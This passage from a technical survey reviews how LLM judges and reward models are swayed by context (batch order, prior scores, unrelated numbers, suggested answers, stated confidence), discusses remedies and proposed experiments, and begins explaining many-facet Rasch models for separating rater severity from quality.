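Averaging only partly removes the effect of the other items in a batch. When the models judged each batch in nine different orders and the majority verdict was used, 52–60% of the disagreements between batches remained. The majority over fifteen different batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8–18% of items. Where the two differed, the batch majority matched human labels more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task, so single-item verdicts are not always better, but they do not depend on which other items are in the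 prompt. For ambiguous items, Xie and Alanwar recommend judging one item per prompt and storing the instructions for reuse to reduce the cost.

A model's verdict can also depend on its earlier verdicts in the same conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The most frequent verdict changed in 15.3% of cases, and five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty.

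Other candidates also affect results when a benchmark compares every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of opponent often mattered more than the choice of judge. The correlation with human judgements was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best opponent than with the worst. The choice of opponent can matter even with an unbiased judge, because losing to an opponent that beats nearly every model reveals little about how the losing models differ from each other.

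### Toward the neighbours or away from them?

An answer's score could rise when it appears next to a strong answer (assimilation), or fall because it looks worse by comparison (contrast). A good test keeps the answer fixed and varies the quality of what comes before it.

The clearest test of this kind, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), had models rate how relevant each document in a series was to a search query. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa2-13B generally scored the same later documents lower when the earlier ones were highly relevant than when they were irrelevant. Human assessors show the same contrast effect.

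In a follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to adopt a personality. They placed four or eight documents of the lowest or highest relevance before documents of middling relevance. Telling the models to be highly agreeable reduced the effect in all eight versions of the test for both Llama 3 models, but in none for GPT-3.5. No personality reliably reduced the effect for all three models, and the study did not measure whether the ratings became more accurate.

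Guerra and colleagues found that Mistral-7B reacted to peer comments in the opposite way from GPT-4o and three other judges. This could be assimilation in Mistral-7B and contrast in the other four, but the peers had already influenced the answers, so the apparent contrast may have another cause. An answer that repeated the peers' mistake might have seemed more credible because six peers agreed with it, and correct comments might have helped the judge spot an error. Either effect would produce the same pattern as contrast without any comparison of quality. Separating these explanations would require sorting the answers by whether they agreed with the peers.

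Temkit reports that models were pulled toward whichever verdict had been more common earlier, but the published figures do not support this. The average bias score was −0.113 after mostly "no" verdicts and +0.053 after mostly "yes" verdicts. By the paper's definition, the first score means that "no" became less common and the second that "yes" became more common, so both sets of earlier verdicts would have pushed the models toward "yes".

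The best evidence for assimilation is that references worth 1 to 4 pull ratings toward their own scores, and that different criteria receive nearly identical scores. The evidence for contrast comes from series of documents, mostly rated by models that are now old. Perhaps an explicit score pulls the next score toward it while a strong text makes the next text look weak, but these studies also differ in their models and tasks. Xie and Alanwar edited scores and texts separately, but they counted changed decisions, which doesn't show whether the changes were due to assimilation or contrast.

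### When should a visible score count?

Ignoring every visible score would also be a mistake, because some of them are good evidence. Suppose that a judge has its own estimate of an answer's quality and sees a colleague's score for the same answer. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination is a precision-weighted average, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error:

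combined estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × prior score, where w = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(prior)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of each rater's error. Suppose the judge's estimate is 7 out of 10 with σ = 1, and the colleague's score is 4 with σ = 2. Then w = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. Its error has a standard deviation of about 0.89, a little less than the judge's. If the colleague were as accurate as the judge, w would be 0.5 and the combined estimate 5.5, so moving from 7 to 5.5 would be a good use of the evidence.

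A random score might seem to deserve a little weight too, as if it came from a very inaccurate colleague. A random number between 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of about 3, which would give w = 0.1. The formula does not apply, however, because it assumes that the score rises with the quality of the answer. To include cases where it does not, write

prior score = a + b × quality + error.

The score's precision as evidence about quality is then b² / σ²(prior). A competent colleague's score has b close to 1. A random score has b = 0, so its precision is zero and it should get no weight. A random 3 is as likely to accompany an excellent answer as a terrible one, so it gives no reason to revise an estimate of the answer's quality.

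The prior scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues were random in this sense, so the correct weight for them was zero. GPT-4.1 gave them a weight of 0.27 on the relativity summary, which would have been correct if they had come from a real earlier rater whose errors were about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4.1's own.

Real prior scores can also deserve less weight than they seem to. Two judges built on similar models may make the same mistakes, so the second score partly repeats the first. In the example with σ = 1 and σ = 2, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the colleague's proper weight from 0.2 to zero. In a revision loop, the earlier score is also for an earlier draft, so the more the revision changed the text, the less informative that score is about the new version.

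A developer can estimate how much weight a judge should give a prior score by using a sample of answers with trusted scores. The judge first scores the answers without seeing the prior scores. A regression then predicts the trusted score from the judge's score and the prior score, and the coefficient on the prior score is the estimated weight. The developer can measure the weight the judge actually gives by varying the prior score at random in the prompt and recording how far the rating moves per point. The judge is over-anchored if the actual weight is larger than the estimated one.

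Even a prior score that deserves weight may be better left out of the prompt. Suppose a judge would have given 7, sees an equally accurate colleague's 4, and sensibly answers 5.5. Averaging the two recorded scores then gives 4.75, in which the colleague's score has three quarters of the weight. Collecting the scores separately and combining them afterwards avoids this double counting.

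## Why do unrelated numbers move a language model's estimate?

A judge that moves its score toward an earlier score may be right to do so, because the earlier score can be evidence about the answer's quality. But when researchers show a language model an unrelated number, such as one from a slot machine, and then ask it to estimate a pelican's weight, any shift toward that number is a mistake. Many models make this mistake, especially when they are unsure of the answer.

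### The anchoring index

Most tests follow the design of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A model answers the same question many times, after a low number in some runs and a high number in others. The anchoring index is the gap between the two sets of answers as a fraction of the gap between the two numbers:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

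An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect on the estimates. An index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the numbers, as they would be if the model repeated them.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado growers use each year. The true figure is 6.9, the low number is 3.65 and the high number is 10.85. If a model's median estimates were 5.0 with the low number and 8.6 with the high number, its index would be the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the numbers, or 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6 on tests of this kind.

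ChatGPT showed a strong effect in an early test, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023). Its estimates averaged 20.8 after a number between 10 and 20, and 106.0 after a number between 100 and 200. People's averages were 22.5 and 80.5. With 15 and 150 as the typical low and high numbers, the index is about 0.63 for ChatGPT and 0.43 for people.

Some researchers use logarithms so that an estimate of twice the true value counts the same as an estimate of half the true value. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gets the two numbers by multiplying the true value by 1.5 and dividing it by 1.5. For a true value of 100, they are 150 and about 67. If the estimates were 110 and 95, the index would be ln(110/95) / ln(150/66.7) = 0.147 / 0.811, or about 0.18.

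### Related and unrelated numbers

Huang and colleagues gave eleven models two kinds of question. In 60 questions, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number and then made its own estimate. The other 40 each came after an unrelated sentence with a number in it. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about a pelican's weight. The table shows, for eight of the models, the share of questions on which the number had a clear effect.

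| Model | Related number | Unrelated number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Unrelated numbers mostly didn't move the larger models' answers, but related numbers still did on about a third of the questions. The two columns use different criteria, so they are only roughly comparable. A related number counted as having a clear effect if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For an unrelated number, the difference had to be significant and average more than 20% of the original answer, in either direction. The second measure also rises when a model's answers vary a lot at random, which may exaggerate the figures for the smallest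 models.

The related numbers also gave some information about the true value, since they lay between half and double it. A model with no information about avocado farming should stay near 10.85 rather than guess 5,000. Some of the effect in the first column may therefore be sensible.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, isolated the number's effect more carefully. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The control prompt replaced the slot machine's number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so any difference in results between the two prompts came from the number alone.

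All four models' estimates moved toward the number, but by very different amounts. A low number lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average estimate by 14% of the range of options, and a high one raised it by 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%. Because the options span the range between the low and high numbers, adding the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index, about 0.34 for the Qwen model and 0.09 for the Llama model. High numbers had the larger effect in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

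Models also differed in a pricing task. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same price every time, whatever number they had seen.

### Numbers written on an image

A rater usually has access to the item it is rating, which might protect it from the influence of unrelated numbers. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested this with 700 street photographs from 14 cities. Six models that accept images rated each photograph's visual appeal from 0 to 10. Text on the photograph read "Rate this image as N/10", where N was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Every photograph appeared with all six numbers, so the numbers carried no information about appeal.

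The numbers shifted the ratings of all six models, by an average of 0.6 points for the least affected model and 2.4 for the most affected. Severely degrading the images had a much smaller effect. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the number on the photograph whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Its ratings were 3.99 points lower with a 0 on the photograph than with no text, and 3.37 points higher with an 8, giving an index of about 0.92. MiniCPM-V-4's ratings shifted by −1.93 and +1.04, giving an index of about 0.37.

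"Rate this image as 8/10" is an instruction, so a model could have been following it. To check, Shalankin tried other wordings on three of the models. "Score: 8/10" had the strongest effect even though it isn't an instruction, so instruction-following can't fully explain the results. "Another person rated this 8/10" generally had the weakest effect. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

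### Copying, hints and weak knowledge

The simplest explanation is that the model copies the number. A language model continues the text before it, and a number that has just appeared is an easy candidate for the next number. Qwen3-VL-8B's ratings look like pure copying. But the models' answers also shifted in the slot machine test, where they had to reply with a letter and so could not just repeat the digits.

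The models could have copied the slot machine's number less directly, by choosing the option that matched it. In that case, the average estimate should have moved most on the questions where the matching option gained most relative to the correct one. The correlation between these two changes ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 across models and directions, so copying probably accounts for only part of the shift. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found that a number shifts the probabilities of the whole range of possible answers.

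The model may also treat the number as a hint. In most writing, a number that comes just before a question is relevant to it. A model that has learned this may give some weight even to a number from a slot machine. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, helps test this idea by separating plausible numbers from irrelevant ones. Jhang's design goes further by presenting the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A model that weighed evidence properly would change its estimate only in the second case.

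Shalankin's results with different wordings are evidence against the explanation that models treat the number as a hint, at least for images. Another person's rating is a better guide to a photograph's quality than an unexplained "Score: 8/10", but it influenced the estimates less.

A model's lack of information about a quantity explains when an unrelated number moves its estimate, but not how. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on familiar facts and on quantities involving invented commodities. The anchoring index was 0 for the facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities. Bose points out that this could be rational, because if a model has no information about a quantity, the only number in the prompt may be the best guess available. But this reasoning applies only if the number could be evidence, so a number from a slot machine should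 get no weight, however little information the model has.

How much an unrelated number moves a model's estimate seems to depend on the model's confidence, whether or not the model is right. Owusu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models could resist the number, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when they were accurate. Post-training also affected susceptibility.

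The way language models choose between answers could produce this pattern. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and a number in the prompt adds one logit (a unit of log-odds) to the answer nearest to it. If that answer had a probability of 50%, it rises to 73%. If it had a probability of 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. The same added logit therefore changes the probabilities much more when the model is unsure than when it is confident, regardless of which answer is correct.

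### Where in the network the effect arises

Huang and colleagues looked for anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions on which the model had been susceptible to it. They ran the model normally and recorded its activations, then added noise to the representations of key words, including the number, which changed the output. Finally, they put the recorded activations back one at a time and measured how far each restored the original output. The words connected with the number mattered only in the first half of the network's layers, and mostly less than the words that named the subject of the question, so the researchers concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

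That conclusion does not hold for every model. Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between components and found that the effect was concentrated in the early layers of the Llama models but in the middle and late layers of the Qwen models. Low and high numbers worked through much the same connections. About two thirds of the 5% of connections that mattered most for low numbers were also in the top 5% for high numbers.

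Further training changed which connections mattered. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of a low number's effect on the choice between the correct option and the matching one. The top 5% taken from the instruction-tuned version instead accounted for only 29%. Anyone who tried to remove anchoring by editing a model's internals would have to recheck the result after each round of training.

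### Remedies

Huang and colleagues tried six remedies on two models. The table shows the share of all 100 questions, related and unrelated together, on which the number still had a clear effect. (A few questions dropped out because the model gave too few usable answers.)

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
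| Supply background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask for a second, more accurate answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrast an early layer's predictions with the final layer's (two versions) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Have the model set its own criteria, then answer again | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Most of these changes amount to a few questions in either direction. The one large improvement came from having Llama-3.1-8B set its own criteria before answering again, which cut the share from 38% to 19% with related numbers. With unrelated numbers, the same method raised the share from 29% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B.

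Huang and colleagues saw reasoning as the most promising direction, partly because the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (25%) and Qwen3-235B (22%), had the lowest overall shares. But GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was only slightly higher, at 27%. The study did not run the same model with and without reasoning, so greater knowledge, rather than reasoning, may explain the lower shares.

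Later evidence is less encouraging. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that no amount of additional reasoning reduced anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced it slightly on all five test questions, but with so few questions the result fell just short of statistical significance. Asking for step-by-step analysis did not remove the effect of numbers on images either. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the number was enough to counter anchoring.

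### What carries over to rubric scoring

None of these experiments asked a model to score a text against a rubric with a plainly unrelated number in the prompt. The closest precedent with text is *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), which asked models to estimate the length of a string of 40 to 60 characters after seeing a small or a large number. The estimates did not move toward the number, and in some versions they moved away from it. Shalankin's models could also see the item they were rating, but their ratings moved a great deal. One difference is that the numbers on the photographs looked like ratings. Seeing the item may therefore keep a judge from being influenced by a number from a slot machine, but not by one that resembles a score.

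A short scale limits which numbers a judge can copy. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 cannot answer 114, but it could still copy a 3 from a question number, a list or an attempt number like the one in the notes that Kapetanovic and colleagues used. Replacing such numbers with Xs, as in the slot machine test, would show whether the judge is copying them.

Preventing a model from copying numbers in the prompt may not make its scores more accurate. When Jhang had models answer probability problems on a shorter response scale, their answers matched numbers from the prompt much less often, but their errors grew.

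The number of possible scores may matter too. With nine options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's estimates moved in the expected direction for both low and high numbers on 66% of the slot machine questions, compared with 40% with five options and 2% with two. The results became more stable from about five to seven options upward, so a pass-or-fail verdict may respond to a stray number differently from a score out of 10. However, the options in that test were lettered and in random order, unlike the points on a rubric.

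If confidence protects judges from stray numbers as it protects estimators, those numbers should mainly change the scores of borderline answers. One result suggests that this protection has limits, because a note with a low prior score changed GPT-4.1's score on the creative writing task even though the model was confident of its original score. But the model may have treated the note as evidence strong enough to override its own judgement. A random number not presented as a score would be a fairer test.

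## Are reward models swayed by context in the same way?

Irrelevant text changes reward models' scores, but no published study appears to have tested whether an unrelated number or an earlier rating does so. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave their notes with prior scores only to prompted judges. In the closest experiments on reward models, researchers attached random confidence scores to responses or added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. Each addition changed which response the models preferred. Whether a change in reward affects training depends on where the added text appears and how developers use the rewards.

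### Where a number could act

A scalar reward model takes the conversation and one response as a single text and computes the reward from its internal representation of the last token. That representation depends on all the earlier text, so the reward could be affected by a number in the user's question, in the response, or in an earlier turn where the user wrote "I'd give that answer 2 out of 10". *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) found that scalar reward models focus disproportionately on later tokens, so a number at the end of a response might have more influence than one early in a long conversation.

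A scalar reward model can't copy the number, because it doesn't write anything. Measuring whether its reward moved toward the number also makes little sense, because rewards have no common scale. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models the same set of one-word replies to a question. The average reward was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another. A test can therefore only measure whether rewards rise or fall as the number grows.

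A generative reward model does have a scale, which its prompt often states. The prompt in *IRPM* (2026) lists score bands, such as 8.0 to 10.0 for "Excellent", and requires the model to base its score on a written critique. A stray number could affect the score directly or through the critique. The model may also produce numbers of its own before it gives a score. One prompt from Liu and colleagues requires criteria with weights, then an analysis, then the scores, so the weights are already in the text when the model writes the scores.

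### When a shift in reward matters

Suppose a number in the prompt adds the same amount, c, to the reward of every response to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels and no preference changes. It also cancels in training methods that score a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's mean, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a response's original reward is r and the group's original mean is m, the response's advantage, the quantity that training uses, is (r + c) − (m + c) = r − m.

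The shift does matter if developers compare rewards with a fixed threshold, for example to decide which responses to keep as training data. It also matters if they compare rewards across prompts, or if the number affects only one response. In the table, three responses to one prompt have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the number lowers each reward it affects by 0.8.

| | No number | Number in the shared prompt | Number in response A only |
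|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reward of B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward of C | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Probability that A beats B | 73% | 73% | 55% |
| Advantage of A over the group mean | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.47 |
| Does A pass a threshold of 1.5? | Yes | No | No |
| Does A beat a response to another prompt with a reward of 1.4? | Yes | No | No |

On a whole-number scale from 1 to 10, a bias that pushes every score equally can still change a comparison. If a number in the context raises every score by one point where possible, responses that would have scored 9 and 10 tie at 10.

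This argument assumes the number shifts every response to the prompt by the same amount. The design of a reward model doesn't guarantee that, because the network processes the prompt and the response together.

### Does shared text shift every response equally?

An experiment on statements about gender and race also tests this. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B as a reward model on answers from a legal advice forum, using upvotes as preferences. The model picked the preferred answer in 79% of pairs. The researchers then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of one or both answers in each pair.

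The model preferred an answer beginning with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement to only the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to only the better answer raised accuracy by 9 points. But when both answers began with the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a point for all five statements tested, as the cancellation argument predicts.

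Accuracy can stay stable while results for individual pairs change, as happened when judges scored items in batches. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern when irrelevant context was added to a language model's input.

A more sensitive test measures the gap between the rewards. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) added a random username or web link to the end of chat prompts. They used the Bradley–Terry probability to measure how confidently 26 reward models preferred the better response. For a scalar model, this probability would not change if the rewards for both responses shifted equally. The average probability fell significantly in 12 models with the username and in 13 with the link. Most of the affected models were scalar, but the username affected the generative model Qwen3-8B, and the link affected Llama-3.1-70B.

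In about half the models, then, irrelevant text in a shared prompt shifted the scores of some responses more than others. The true share could be higher, because the test could detect only a fall in the average score gap between responses, not changes that cancelled out. A fall also doesn't show how often the preferred response changed, since a gap can shrink without reversing.

The wording of a question can also change how far apart the rewards for different replies are. Christian and colleagues scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also replaced "greatest" with "best" or "worst". With "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only in five of the models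 individually.

A change in the spread of rewards does not cancel out. If two replies differ by 1.0 in reward under one wording and by 0.3 under another, the probability of preferring the better one falls from 73% to 57%. However, "best" and "worst" call for different answers, so the rewards ought to change. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing, and their scores were highly correlated in all ten models. The experiment shows that a prompt can change the gaps between rewards, but it provides little evidence about the effect of irrelevant context.

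### Answer order and suggested answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and among the strongest available. In one test, the prompt asked a question and listed four possible answers in a sentence. They moved the correct answer from the start of the list to the end and left the responses unchanged. On school mathematics, this changed accuracy by 4 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it changed the four recent models' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. All the responses to a question shared the same prompt, so accuracy could change only if the order of the list affected some responses' scores more than others'.

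In another test, the user's message in the shared prompt included a suggested answer ("I think the answer is …"), which was a number in the mathematics questions. Fein and colleagues looked at questions where the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong number, the least susceptible model switched to it on 25% of these questions and the most susceptible on 87%.

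This is strong evidence that a number in the prompt can change a reward model's preference. However, the number was a claim about the answer, and the models preferred the response that repeated it. An unrelated number might similarly lead them to prefer a response that happened to contain it. The test does not show whether a number would change the reward of an essay that does not contain it.

### Random numbers attached to responses

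In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same response and added "Confidence:" and a random number to each, from 0 to 3 for one copy and from 7 to 10 for the other. An instruction at the start explained that the number was the response's confidence score. They tested a scalar reward model and a model trained by direct preference optimization, which can also be used to supply rewards. Both consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the numbers.

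These numbers were random, but the models may have preferred the claim of confidence rather than the larger number. Fein and colleagues found a similar preference without using numbers. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points across their five models. In a related test, though, they replaced the 0-to-10 confidence scale with "low", "medium" and "high" because some models were biased toward particular numbers, so numbers may have some effect beyond what they mean.

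One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose illustrates the risk of comparing rewards across prompts. It removes the stated confidence, scores the response alone and compares the reward with a running average from earlier training. It then adds this adjustment to the reward, with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

adjustment = 2 × (reward − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

A response with a reward of 1.0, a running average of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a bonus of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If a stray number in the prompt lowered the reward to 0.2, the adjustment would be 2 × (−0.3) × 0.4 = −0.24. The response would lose reward for being confident, even though its quality had not changed.

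### Correcting the training data

Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect of the statements by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen statements in front and the original preference label kept. A reward model trained on this larger dataset was much less sensitive to the statements and almost as accurate on ordinary pairs. Training with statements about race also reduced sensitivity to statements about gender, and vice versa, though by less than training with the same kind of statement. The model still preferred answers with no statement.

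The same method could use random numbers in place of the statements. *reWordBench* (2025) similarly trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This also made the model more robust to other kinds of changes it wasn't trained on.

Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model, but they taught it to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. That makes sense for confidence, which should match quality. An unrelated number should not affect any response's score, so the training pairs would need to teach the model to ignore it.

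### Correcting internal representations

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal representation without retraining it. For each bias, they collected representations of responses with a feature, such as great length, and of matched responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for the feature. They then removed that direction from the representation h of each new response:

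h′ = h − (p · h)p

A scalar reward is a weighted sum of the entries in h, with weights w. The correction changes the reward by −(p · h)(w · p). For example, if p · h is 2 and w · p is 0.5, the reward falls by 1.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had each model choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The correct ones came in a concise version (171 words on average) and a long version (477 words). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution. Guessing would give 50%.

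| Reward model | Concise version | Long version | Long version after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model favoured long solutions so strongly that it looked accurate when the correct solution was the long one. The four recent models had the opposite bias, perhaps because their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length. The correction narrowed the gap in all five models. A similar correction for hedging cut the average loss of accuracy from 23 percentage points to about zero. Combining several corrections lowered average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

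The method failed on suggested answers, the bias most like anchoring. In mathematics, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B follow wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%. When the model would otherwise have been wrong, a correct suggestion helped it only 28% of the time, down from 96%. Fein and colleagues concluded that the model represents agreement with the user in much the same direction as useful information, so removing one damages the other.

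They expect the same difficulty with model style. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower rewards to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Style is hard to separate from content, so removing a single direction is unlikely to work.

Successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) found that a length penalty during GRPO training shortened responses as intended but made the trained model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Anyone who trained a reward model to ignore numbers would need to recheck its other biases, and those of the models trained with it.

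### The missing experiment

A direct test of anchoring would score the same responses several times, changing only the added text, which would contain a randomly chosen number. The test must also include a version with Xs in place of the number, because extra text such as usernames and links is already known to change rewards even when it contains no rating.

| Added text | What it would measure |
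|---|---|
| None | The ordinary reward |
| "Ticket number: X" | The effect of irrelevant text |
| "Ticket number: 2" or "Ticket number: 9" | The effect of an unrelated number |
| "Earlier rating: X out of 10" | The effect of mentioning a rating |
| "Earlier rating: 2 out of 10" or "Earlier rating: 9 out of 10" | The effect of the rating itself |

The text should appear in the prompt in some runs, and in an earlier turn or at the end of a single response in others. The test should include scalar and generative models built from the same language model and trained on the same preference data. Otherwise, a difference between the two types could come from their training. Each generative model would also need to score each response several times, because its scores vary from run to run.

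For each response, the shift is the reward with the number minus the reward with the X. Averaging the shifts over all responses to a prompt gives the shared part, which cancels when those responses are compared with each other. Subtracting this average from each shift leaves the part that can change which response the model prefers. If a number shifted three responses by −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, the shared part would be −0.8, and −0.1, 0 and +0.1 would remain. Dividing both parts by the standard deviation of each model's ordinary rewards would make models with different scales comparable.

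The researchers should also count how many preferences reversed. If a number in the prompt shifted the scores of all responses by nearly the same large amount, it would do little harm to training based on pairs or groups of responses. It could still change which responses pass a fixed threshold.

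## How does a many-facet Rasch model separate quality from severity?

A many-facet Rasch model separates quality from severity by comparing raters who scored the same responses. A rater's low average may come from harshness or from weak responses, but when two raters score the same response, its quality can't explain a difference between their scores. The model combines many of these comparisons to place every response and every rater on a single scale.

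In 1890, F. Y. Edgeworth found that examiners' leniency varied about half as much as candidates' ability, according to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. Training doesn't remove these differences in leniency. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that correcting the scores is easier and fairer than changing how judges see the work.

### Rasch's two-term model

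The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960, for tests with right and wrong answers:

log(P / (1 − P)) = B − D

P is the probability that a person answers a question correctly. B is the person's ability and D is the question's difficulty, both in logits. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry formula, with ability and difficulty in place of the two rewards.

The model subtracts the question's difficulty, D, from the person's ability, so comparisons between people don't depend on the question. If two people have abilities of 2 and 1, their log-odds of success differ by 1 on both easy and hard questions, because D cancels. Rasch practitioners call this property invariance.

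The same cancellation makes it possible to compare two raters without knowing how good the responses are. Suppose judges A and B each pass or fail the same 100 responses, and let a judge's severity take the place of difficulty. They agree on 60 responses. On the other 40, A passes 30 that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails. Under the model, when exactly one judge passes a response, the odds that it was A are

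e^(severity of B − severity of A).

The quality of the response cancels out, so strong and weak responses can be counted together. The observed odds are 3 to 1, so B is harsher than A by ln 3, or 1.10 logits.

### Adding score categories and raters

Most rubrics allow more than two scores. David Andrich's 1978 rating scale model treats the scores as a series of steps, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on. Each step has a threshold, the point on the logit scale where the two neighbouring scores are equally likely. The thresholds can be any distance apart. Averaging raw scores, by contrast, treats every step as equally large. Niu, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that rubric scores rarely support this assumption.

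Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, his doctoral dissertation, extended the model to raters. The standard form is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pₙᵢⱼₖ | Probability that response n gets score k on criterion i from rater j |
| Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ | Probability that it gets the next lower score, k − 1 |
| θₙ | Quality of response n |
| βᵢ | Difficulty of getting a high score on criterion i |
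| αⱼ | Severity of rater j |
| τₖ | Threshold between scores k − 1 and k |

Each source of variation is a facet, and an analyst can add others, such as the task or the prompt condition, by subtracting more terms. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same formula to news-style rating data, where the responses are summaries and the raters are language models.

### A worked example

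For example, a rater of severity 0 might score a response of quality 1 on a single criterion of difficulty 0, using a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. The log-odds of the three steps are 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 0 − 1 = 0.

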